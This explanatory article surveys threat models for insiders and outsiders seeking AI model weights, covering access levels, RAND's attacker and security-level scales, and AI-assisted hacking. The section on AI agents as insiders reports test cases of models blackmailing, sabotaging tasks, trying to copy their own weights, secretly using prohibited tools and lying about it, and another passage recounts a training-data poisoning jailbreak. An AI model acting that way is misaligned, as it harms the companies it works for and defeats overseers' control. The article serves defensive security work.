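# Threat models for attackers with internal access to AI model weights and infrastructure

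## What a threat model states and what internal access means

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities so that engineers can judge a system's security against that attacker. For companies that build large AI models, the threat models with the most at stake involve internal access. Internal access is any ability, authorized or not, to read, copy or change a company's non-public AI assets or the machines that hold them. The most important of these assets are the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

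Weights attract thieves because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the finished model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

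### Goal, knowledge and abilities

A woman keeps a necklace in a bedroom drawer in her flat. A passing burglar wants anything portable, knows nothing about the flat and has a screwdriver. A dishonest cleaner wants the necklace, knows which drawer it is in and when the owner is at work, and has a key. A stronger lock on the front door stops the burglar but not the cleaner, so nobody can judge whether the lock is good enough until the owner says which of them it has to stop.

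The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* gives a similar example from machine learning, in which an image-sharing site uses a model to find and remove violent pictures. An attacker who wants to keep a violent picture online and knows the model's internals can calculate which small changes to the picture will push the model's verdict towards "harmless". Without the internals, the attacker has to submit variants and watch how the model's confidence scores change, which is harder still if the site hides the scores and limits the number of tries. Hiding the scores doesn't hinder a different attacker who wants the site to remove someone else's harmless picture, because that attacker can report similar pictures as violent and hope that the site trains its next model on the reports.

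Stating the assumptions also makes a security claim testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence because a claim without one is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If the defender doesn't specify an attacker, they can dismiss every successful attack as out of scope, and a critic can always imagine an attacker strong enough to win. A precise threat model can still be irrelevant, because its hypothetical attacker may not exist in the real world, as *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out.

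### What a vendor keeps, and where

The taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), from the US standards agency NIST (2025), describes a typical training pipeline for a language model. Training on very large quantities of raw internet text first produces a base model that predicts the next token. Engineers then train the base model further on a small, high-quality set of ideal answers. They also train a separate reward model on people's comparisons between answers, and use its scores to shape the final model by reinforcement learning. Each stage produces its own weights, so a vendor may hold several models that no customer ever queries. The later stages also curb harmful outputs, so a copy of the base model lacks those curbs.

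To answer customers, the vendor loads the final weights into the memory of serving machines, which are computers with specialised processors. The product usually also includes a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), filters that inspect requests and answers, and logs that record them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, gives the example of Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The top layers can block most attacks and do not necessarily use machine learning. The paper concludes that a threat model should describe the whole system.

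Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, divide an AI system into learned models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. They add that for an attacker who already has access to the computers, an ordinary cyber attack on the AI components is often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature.

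The same weights can sit in several places at once. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a vendor has to protect them:

- model training
- the research environment, mainly for work on large models that have already gone through training, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose)
- internal deployment, for the organisation's own use
- public API deployment, where customers' programs send queries over an application programming interface and may also fine-tune the model
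- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently.

Training runs, public APIs and on-premises deployments differ in who has access to the weights and in what the software must do with them. Training software has to update the weights continually, while a public API only has to read them unless customers can fine-tune the model. On-premises deployment puts the weights on machines that the vendor doesn't administer, so potential insiders include people who don't work for the vendor.

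### A ladder of access

The lowest level of access is the one every customer has. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit still updates, has one entry for reaching a model indirectly, *AI-Enabled Product or Service*, and another for querying it directly, *AI Model Inference API Access*. Even at this level, some interfaces return only text, while others add log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model found each token. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit tools for explaining a model's decisions, describes interfaces that return gradients, which show how the output would change if the input changed slightly. An attacker can learn far more from a gradient than from an answer alone, even though the parameters stay hidden.

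At the next level of access, the attacker knows the architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training begins. RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights. It is a small amount of information that many researchers and engineers need for their work, and any of them can memorize it. At the level after that, the attacker can read the training data. Vendors scrape much of this data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they never had exclusive control of all of it.

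Most short accounts leave out what *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access, in which an outside evaluator can run arbitrary processes on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Being able to read the weights is greater access, but still less than possessing a copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who has already broken into a model server and can read unencrypted weights, but who is not physically in the data centre and must still send the weights out over the server's network. The paper also assumes that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. MITRE likewise lists collection (gathering the data to be taken) and exfiltration (moving it out) as separate tactics.

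Changing the weights is a separate capability. The attacker in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) can read and rewrite the full weight file, for instance through a compromised publishing account, but never sees users' queries or the model's outputs. This attacker could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, but could not directly observe it working.

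At the highest level of access, the attacker controls the serving machines and could read customers' queries, replace the model or switch off its filters. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey about robots and similar systems, puts this sort of attacker in the category "system-level adversary", which may reach network links, credentials and cloud interfaces as well as the model.

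A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. For example, a customer who fine-tunes a model through a public API changes its parameters without reading them. Attackers can also influence weights without any internal access. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recount how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The text entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get around its safety guardrails. How much access an attacker can gain depends heavily on resources, which RAND grades in five classes of attacking operation.

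### Knowing, reading and writing

A person can keep knowledge of a system after losing access to it. When an employee leaves, the company can close their account the same afternoon, but they take with them whatever they remember about the architecture. NIST treats knowledge and capabilities as separate dimensions of an attack. It also notes that an attacker who can read the code, data or parameters but not modify them may still gain the knowledge that stronger attacks require.

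A threat model also needs to separate read access from write access. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) formally defines AC(a, AT) as the access that an attacker AT has to an asset a, such as the model, the code or a dataset. In the black-box case, AC(a, AT) = ∅ for every asset, so the attacker has no direct access and can only use the query interface. In the white-box case, AC(a, AT) is "read" or "write" for some set of internal assets. The notation is useful because it attaches a permission to each asset, but the white-box definition doesn't preserve that detail. Someone who can read one dataset and someone who can overwrite the production model both satisfy it.

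Information security has long divided what such permissions put at risk into three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see sensitive information, integrity means that only authorised people can create or alter it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a confidentiality breach at an AI vendor is the theft of model weights, and their example of an integrity breach is a backdoor in a frontier model. A vendor could protect confidentiality well and integrity badly, or the reverse, because theft can leave the vendor's own copy unchanged and tampering need not reveal any information.

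| Access | What the attacker can do | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send inputs and see outputs | Availability, through overload; confidentiality, where outputs reveal too much |
| Knowledge of the architecture | Describe or imitate the design | Confidentiality of the design |
| Reading the training data | Inspect the data, and copy it if a way out exists | Confidentiality of the data |
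| Running processes on the model | Study its internals without a copy | Confidentiality, in part |
| Reading the weights | Inspect them, and copy them if a way out exists | Confidentiality of the weights |
| Changing the weights | Alter the model's behaviour or ruin it | Integrity and availability |
| Controlling the serving machines | See traffic, swap models, disable filters, stop the service | All three |

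Published sources classify attacks differently. *Security and Privacy* counts corrupting a model until it is useless as an attack on availability, whereas Banerjee and Aarne call it sabotage and classify it as an attack on integrity. NIST uses "privacy" where most security specialists would write "confidentiality", and for generative AI it adds another attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting past the owner's restrictions on what the model will do. Weight theft can also serve that goal, because a stolen copy runs without the vendor's monitoring. RAND's report covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights but excludes integrity and availability, so meeting its highest standard would show little about a vendor's resistance to tampering.

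### Black-box, grey-box and white-box

Most research papers reduce all this to three labels. Broadly, a black-box attacker can only send queries, a grey-box attacker knows some of the internals, and a white-box attacker knows all of them. NIST's definition of white-box requires full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). Its grey-box category includes an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. MITRE's ATLAS entry for the top level of access, *Full AI Model Access*, equates "white-box" with complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the class ontology (the set of categories the model can assign), and does not mention training data.

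An intruder who takes the weights but never sees the training data is a white-box attacker according to MITRE and a grey-box attacker according to NIST. Research papers also disagree about whether a white-box attacker has the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues collected published definitions and found one of a white-box attacker who has the training data, another of a white-box attacker who doesn't, and one of a "gray-box" attacker who knows almost everything except the training data. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses "white-box" for an attacker who has the full model and tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set, which implies that the attacker can't see that set.

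Related fields have extended the terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" further. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, a grey-box investigator has logs, system prompts and configuration but no weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code and logs in a fourth category, "outside-the-box".

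Researchers disagree about whether white-box attackers exist. *Divided We Fall* (2025) holds that real adversaries cannot obtain white-box access, so the category is mainly useful for research and testing. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the label to open-source models, insiders and leaks. The first paper's claim cannot be right for models whose developers have published the weights, because anyone can download them.

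Published weights also show how little the label "white-box" specifies, since it covers both a researcher with a downloaded copy and an intruder in a vendor's production system. The researcher can read every parameter, compute gradients for as long as the budget allows and modify the model at will, all without being monitored. MITRE notes that such offline work is hard to detect. But the researcher's changes affect only that copy, and no customer's queries pass through it. The intruder may have read exactly the same parameters, but with write access could also alter the model that every customer uses, and with control of the servers could see what customers type. The intruder also has limited time, works on machines that keep logs, and may find no way to move the weights out. NIST's term "model control" is similarly broad, covering both public fine-tuning services and openly available weights.

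*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society, includes harmonised terminology among the field's priorities. Listing what an attacker knows and can access avoids the need for agreed terms. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) did this rather than redefine the vocabulary again. It listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness at the time of use, and whether the attacker may send queries. For an attacker inside a vendor's systems, the list also has to include what the attacker can do to each asset. One sentence can be specific enough for an engineer to test a system against it: "The attacker can read the production weights but not change them, cannot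 see customers' queries, knows how the filters work, and can move data out only through the company network."

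## Who could gain internal access

Whether an attacker can get inside an AI company depends on what they can spend and what access they already have. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* combines both in a scale of five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The scale grades operations rather than organisations, so a capable hacker group may count as OC2 when it treats a company as a low-priority target, but could mount an OC3 operation against a target it cared about more.

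Each class has a rough upper limit, which RAND describes as a team with a deadline and a budget:

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
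| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has far less) | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
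| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC1 includes many hobbyists, as well as experienced hackers who attack at random. OC3 includes world-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. OC4 covers many of the leading state-sponsored groups, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that are the highest priority for the most capable states.

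By definition, each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, since real attackers' funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access can vary independently. It uses the classes anyway because companies and policymakers need distinct steps for setting security requirements. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes.

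### How RAND scored 38 attack vectors

RAND also listed 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. It scored the feasibility of each vector from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of five classes of operation. The table gives the range of scores within each category for three of those classes.

| Category | What it involves | Vectors | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
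|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software flaws to make a machine obey the attacker | 4 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Misusing passwords or keys that belong to real users | 4 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining the access control system | Defeating the encryption, login or permission system itself | 4 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Finding a misconfiguration, a less secure copy or another way round | 3 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
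| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting machine-learning software, or reconstructing a model from its answers | 5 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 3–5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, picking up signals that hardware leaks, or reaching isolated networks | 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 3–5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | Reaching machines or buildings by stealth or force | 7 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Supply chain attacks | Coming in through a supplier's products, code or information | 3 | 1 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
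| Human intelligence | Bribing, threatening or planting people, or gaining leverage over the company | 5 | 1 | 1–4 | 5 |

The scores come mainly from RAND's interviews with experts. The report's breakdown lists 32 of them, though its conclusion gives the total as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security, and four had previously worked at such companies. Six came from national security jobs in government and six from the information security industry. Two specialised in insider threats.

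RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence that the vector had succeeded in a real attack on any digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that had never become public. The list leaves out attacks that are less likely to be part of a theft, such as poisoning a model's training data.

A score estimates the chance that a single operation could carry out the vector against an average technology company with only widely available security measures. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, for more than 80 percent. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the estimate assumes that the target has that defence. An operation succeeds only if it makes real progress towards the weights, so running code on a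 random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count.

The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks, so a low score for an armed break-in may reflect reluctance as much as inability.

Experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on RAND's tentative scores over several rounds, and finally discussed them in person at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a mathematical average. RAND overrode experts when documented attacks contradicted their estimates. This probably raised more scores than it lowered, because records of past attacks can prove that a vector is feasible but not that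 it is infeasible.

In the results, the easiest attacks are ordinary ones such as exploiting unpatched software, deceiving staff and using carelessly exposed credentials. These three score 3 even for OC1, while 28 of the 38 vectors score 1 for that class. Thirteen vectors score 4 or 5 for OC3, and 29 do for OC5. Bribery and extortion have the largest jump between neighbouring classes, from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3.

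RAND reports that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. They include placing a trained candidate in a job at the company, gaining leverage over the company itself, evading physical access controls and breaking in with weapons. The published table lists nine such vectors. The extra one is probably military takeover, which scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5. RAND suggests that many companies may not be considering these vectors, because a company that plans only for criminals doesn't need to defend against them.

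"Infeasible" is a strong word for a score that allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. If ten groups each made one independent attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. RAND gives the same warning without the arithmetic. Having to combine vectors, however, lowers the chance of success. An attacker who had to complete three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, would complete all three only about 34 percent of the time. A score is therefore not the probability that a given attacker will steal the weights.

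### The 2026 study of design know-how

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to the theft of techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Like a model's architecture, this know-how is harder to guard than the weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

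The study drew on 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts at greater length. Before the workshop, participants filled in yes-or-no worksheets on how feasible each attack was and how well various defences worked. The researchers combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the perceived strength of attackers and defences to find where a proposed security level was too weak or too strong.

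The resulting list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new:

- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing out secrets through seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside a building
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

The other 38 are not simply the 2024 list. The newer study gives seduction its own entry, for instance, and drops password guessing.

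The experts consistently ranked human intelligence, the gathering of information from people, as the highest-priority threat, and they were concerned about careless employees as well as spies. Staff can reveal sensitive details in casual conversation, at conferences or on social occasions, and technical controls alone can't prevent this. The experts also judged several attack vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, deception of staff and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to human and process failures by the defender, which an attacker can exploit without much technical skill.

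The 2024 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable. In 2024 a 4 stood for a 60 to 80 percent chance of success. The 2026 scores were derived from yes-or-no answers, so a 4 is more a measure of how widely the experts agreed that an attack was feasible. The panel's makeup may also have influenced the result, since three members specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. Still, human sources also ranked high in 2024, so the change of asset is not the only reason for their high rank. In the 2024 table, all five human intelligence vectors score 5 for OC5, and running unauthorised code is the only other category where every vector does.

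### Insiders: few resources, much access

OC3 combines two very different attackers. One is a crime syndicate with ten experienced professionals, up to $1 million and no existing access to the company. The other is an insider, who might be a senior member of the research team, with much less money and hacking expertise but significant access to sensitive resources. RAND groups them together because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment. The defences overlap only partly, so a company that wants protection at this level has to adopt both sets of measures.

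Because OC3 groups different kinds of attackers, its column gives the score of whichever member of the class is best at each vector, and the combined scores may not describe any actual attacker. A syndicate may be good at finding software flaws but have no access to the research network, while a disgruntled researcher has the access but may never have exploited a flaw. A company that reads the column as a profile of one person will overestimate that person. The column is more realistic for a syndicate that recruits an employee, for example through bribery, which scores 4 at OC3.

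Experts in the 2024 study generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. RAND notes that insider threats span many of the study's nine categories, so they extend beyond the human intelligence category.

**Employees** start with valid credentials and know the systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which describes the results of a US government programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, says that they therefore don't need the elaborate intrusion an outsider does. They can also more easily plant triggers, poison training sets and steal weights. The report concludes that even junior staff could pose a substantial threat.

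An employee can be an insider risk without intending harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) cites US government definitions under which an insider may cause damage "wittingly or unwittingly". Under these definitions, an engineer who mishandles a sensitive file by mistake is as much an insider risk as one who sells it. A threat model that covers only deliberate betrayal omits such mistakes, as well as the researcher who says too much to a friendly stranger at a conference.

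Some employees are hostile from their first day. A capable adversary can train its own people and help them become strong applicants for sensitive jobs, which RAND calls candidate placement. RAND scores this vector 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as costly but highly effective, and point out that a state can use agents it trained long before it chose the target. Gekker and colleagues say companies and governments should work together on vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities.

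**Former staff** may pass on their knowledge for money, out of conviction or to advance their careers at a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that many may not realise that what they remember is a protected secret. A former employee may be all an attacker needs to obtain know-how, but is mostly useful as a guide to the systems if the attacker wants the weights.

**Contractors** can hold the same permissions as employees while working for another firm, so a threat model that covers only a company's own employees would miss them. Pistillo and colleagues note that US insider-risk rules extend to government contractors, and their examples include Edward Snowden, who had access to classified information as a National Security Agency contractor.

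**Suppliers** are harder to classify. A supplier's engineer who can log in to the AI company's systems is an insider in the ordinary sense. A supplier may also hold sensitive information on its own machines, where an outsider can steal it. In other cases the supplier has no access, but an attacker tampers with the equipment or code it delivers, possibly without its knowledge. RAND puts these routes in its supply chain category, where attacks through the services, equipment and code that a company uses score 4 for OC3, and attacks through vendors who hold information score 2.

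### AI agents with internal permissions

AI companies now also give internal permissions to software agents, which are AI models that can take actions such as editing code or running programs. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such agents meet the usual definition of an insider, under which an insider has authorised access to valuable resources and takes actions that cause damage, intentionally or not. Their memorandum concerns AI models in US government agencies, but the definition does not depend on who the employer is.

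The evidence that agents might cause such damage comes largely from tests. Researchers have seen models leak information, attempt blackmail, sabotage tasks and try to copy their own weights elsewhere. They have also seen models secretly use prohibited tools and lie about what they had done, which could increase the harm or delay its discovery. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in controlled, adversarial tests may not carry over to deployment, though they say odd behaviour has occasionally occurred outside the laboratory.

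They go further and call the risk from AI agents "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. This is plausible for the harm, since deleting a dataset does the same damage whether an agent or an employee does it. It is less convincing for defence, because a company can record an agent's every action, test the agent thousands of times before giving it any permissions, and switch it off at once, which it can't do with employees. But many copies of an agent may run with the same flaw, and an outsider may be able to redirect an agent by planting instructions in the text it reads.

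Rules for insider risk often don't cover AI agents, because most official definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues think this gap could make models a greater risk than people, for whom detection programmes already exist.

An agent can be dangerous without any goal of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe coding assistants that can search a company's entire codebase. If an employee who is allowed to see only one project asks such an assistant for help, its suggestions may include secrets from another, because the assistant's broader permissions bypass the access controls between projects. An attacker who took over that employee's account could get these secrets in the same way.

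A malicious employee could also use a model to help carry out an attack. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists this among the ways that companies' internal models add to ordinary insider threats, and notes that the models are also valuable targets for theft. It suggests that an internal model would be no easier for an outsider to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

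Threat modelling for "AI self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, ranked fifth among the most cost-effective priorities in the agenda by Gekker and colleagues. Several authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and the agenda discloses that its recommendations could expand those companies' markets. RAND had independent reviewers examine the agenda with this conflict in mind.

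AI agents fit awkwardly into OC3, which covers both insiders and cybercrime syndicates. RAND describes insiders as having a lot of access but little hacking expertise, which makes them very different from syndicates. An AI agent could have both an employee's access and a professional hacker's skill, and the 2024 scores have no column for that combination.

### Where the estimates are weakest

The experts in the 2024 study mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws and misusing credentials. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and nontrivial access to data or networks. Their opinions varied especially on the use of signals that hardware gives off, such as electromagnetic emissions, and on access to large numbers of zero-days, which are flaws that a software maker has not yet discovered or fixed. They agreed mainly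 that no one could be certain about AI-specific attacks.

Opinions also converged less for OC4 and OC5 than for OC1 to OC3, so the scores are least reliable for the most capable attackers. RAND publishes one number per cell without the spread of opinion behind it, so readers can't tell whether everyone agreed on a 3 or whether it is the midpoint between optimists and pessimists.

Professional background seems to explain some of the disagreement. In the 2026 study, some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections were necessary or worth their cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that others have never seen, or may just be used to worrying about them. Outsiders can't tell which, because the relevant cases are secret.

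Secrecy also biases estimates based on known attacks. According to RAND, most operations by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counting recorded incidents would therefore underestimate how often states use advanced methods and how well those methods work. RAND reasonably tried to correct for this by relying on expert testimony, but readers have to take that testimony on trust.

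Analysts who want to avoid relying on testimony usually estimate what an attack would cost, but RAND argues that this method fails for states. If a flaw giving control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, an analyst might conclude that only someone willing to pay $500,000 for the target would use it. But a state that already keeps a stock of such flaws has paid most of the cost in advance. Using one again adds little expense, though the victim may notice and the flaw may become known.

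States can also keep using the same flaw for a long time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for individual zero-days, and an earlier RAND finding that an average of 6.9 years passes between when an exploit developer discovers a flaw and when someone else publicly discloses it. Even the most expensive flaw may cost little per attack if a state uses it against many targets over several years.

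The budgets in the OC definitions, $10 million for OC4 and $1 billion for OC5, each cover a single operation, on top of infrastructure that already exists. Some figures RAND collected suggest how large that infrastructure is. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a newspaper report, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations.

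RAND also says its scores may be too low, because states probably have methods that the experts had never heard of and new methods will appear. Most of the analysis also assumes a foreign state working in secret. A company would have a much harder time if its own government's intelligence services were willing to use state power against it at home.

The scores, however, assume an attack on a company with basic security. An AI company that has invested heavily in protecting its weights should be harder to attack. Even so, the 2024 study lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

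### Whether AI-assisted hacking has overtaken the scores

The 2024 scores were meant to describe what was feasible at the time, and AI has since made hacking faster and cheaper. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers used agent software designed for security testing, and ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that this made attacks faster, larger in scale and more persistent, but that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

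A week later the NCSC published a more alarming blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) recounts that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range (a mock network for practising attacks) built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The range's designers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet. The two posts are compatible because the November one described attacks on real organisations, while the December one described what models could do in a test.

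AI capabilities seen in tests can quickly reach criminals. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test for which researchers had turned off the safeguards. Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected openly available models to be able to do the same within months. The following month, CyberScoop reported that the security company XBOW had found cheaper and open-weight models good enough at hacking to be worth their price, which was not necessarily true six months earlier.

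Three barriers had kept criminals from using AI, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026): access, price, and little incentive to change tactics that already worked. Researchers told Axios that all three barriers were starting to fall. At the Black Hat security conference, researchers from Accenture and Google Cloud said that criminal and state-aligned groups were testing AI models for attacks on corporate networks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Some had turned to open-weight models to avoid the restrictions on commercial ones.

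Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* examined how attackers were using AI and found that their sophistication varied widely with how much they themselves knew. At least in these cases, AI seems to amplify skill more than replace it, so it doesn't let just anyone hack like a professional.

This affects RAND's scale differently depending on how one reads the definitions. RAND compares operations by capability, so an operation belongs in OC3 if it is roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months. One person with good AI agents might meet that standard. On this reading, the scores can stay as they are, but more attackers belong in the higher classes. If one instead reads the classes literally, as one person with $1,000 or $10,000, the scores for OC1 and OC2 are now probably too low. Either way, a company that chose its defences expecting only small-time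 attackers should revisit that decision.

The change is unlikely to be equal across the nine categories. RAND put an asterisk beside seven vectors that it thought could change very rapidly: the five AI-specific attacks, social engineering and password cracking. It didn't mark any of the four vectors for running unauthorised code, although much of the recent evidence of progress is in finding and exploiting software flaws. For these four vectors and for attacks on credentials, a cautious company might read the table one column to the right, assuming that an OC2 attacker now has an OC3 attacker's chances of success. Nobody has tested that adjustment, and defenders can use AI as well. There is much less reason to apply it to bribery, break-ins or intercepting communications, which still require money, people on the ground or state powers.

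Insiders may gain more from AI than outsiders do. RAND ranks insiders no higher than OC3, partly because they have few resources and little hacking expertise. AI can supply some of that expertise. An employee of a frontier AI company may also have access to unreleased models on the same network as the weights.

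## What stands between an attacker and the weights

Even an insider usually can't just copy a capable AI model's weights and leave. A company can vet its staff, guard its buildings, cut network connections, cap outgoing data and let people use a model without letting them copy it. Each barrier stops only some attackers, so the protection depends on how the company combines the barriers.

### The five security levels

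RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each combine barriers against one class of attacker. For every level, RAND and its experts listed the minimum measures they thought a system would need. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The lists are rough benchmarks, and RAND warns against treating them as a complete standard.

| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | Where the weights are | Who can reach them | Independent layers |
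|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mainly in cloud data centres | Relevant groups of employees | None required |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | On servers only, never on laptops | The whole development team | None required |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | In a few centrally managed places | At most 100 people, through restricted interfaces | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | In physically separate installations with capped connections | As SL3, with closer vetting | Four |
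| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a fully isolated network or in specialised tamper-proof devices | Nobody alone | Eight |

SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice applied everywhere, such as prompt software updates, hardware login keys and a response team on call at all hours. It leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level. A company could meet every SL2 item and have no defence against a researcher who decides to sell the weights. SL3 is the first level to include insiders. It assumes the attacker has access or abilities the defender didn't expect, whether from a job at the company, an unknown software flaw or long study of the system.

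Security level 3 (SL3) and above require independent layers of security. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. Suppose each layer had a 10 percent chance of failing against a certain attacker. Two independent layers would both fail 1 percent of the time, four would all fail 0.01 percent of the time, and eight would all fail once in 100 million attempts. Real layers are rarely this independent, because one administrator may control several of them, or several may rely on the same processor.

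Extra spending on one kind of barrier doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a less secure copy of the weights exists, an attacker can steal it and ignore the rest of the system.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

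Companies don't publish their security levels. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave a personal estimate, now a year and a half old, that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few possibly starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make the highest level achievable. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on several of the barriers.

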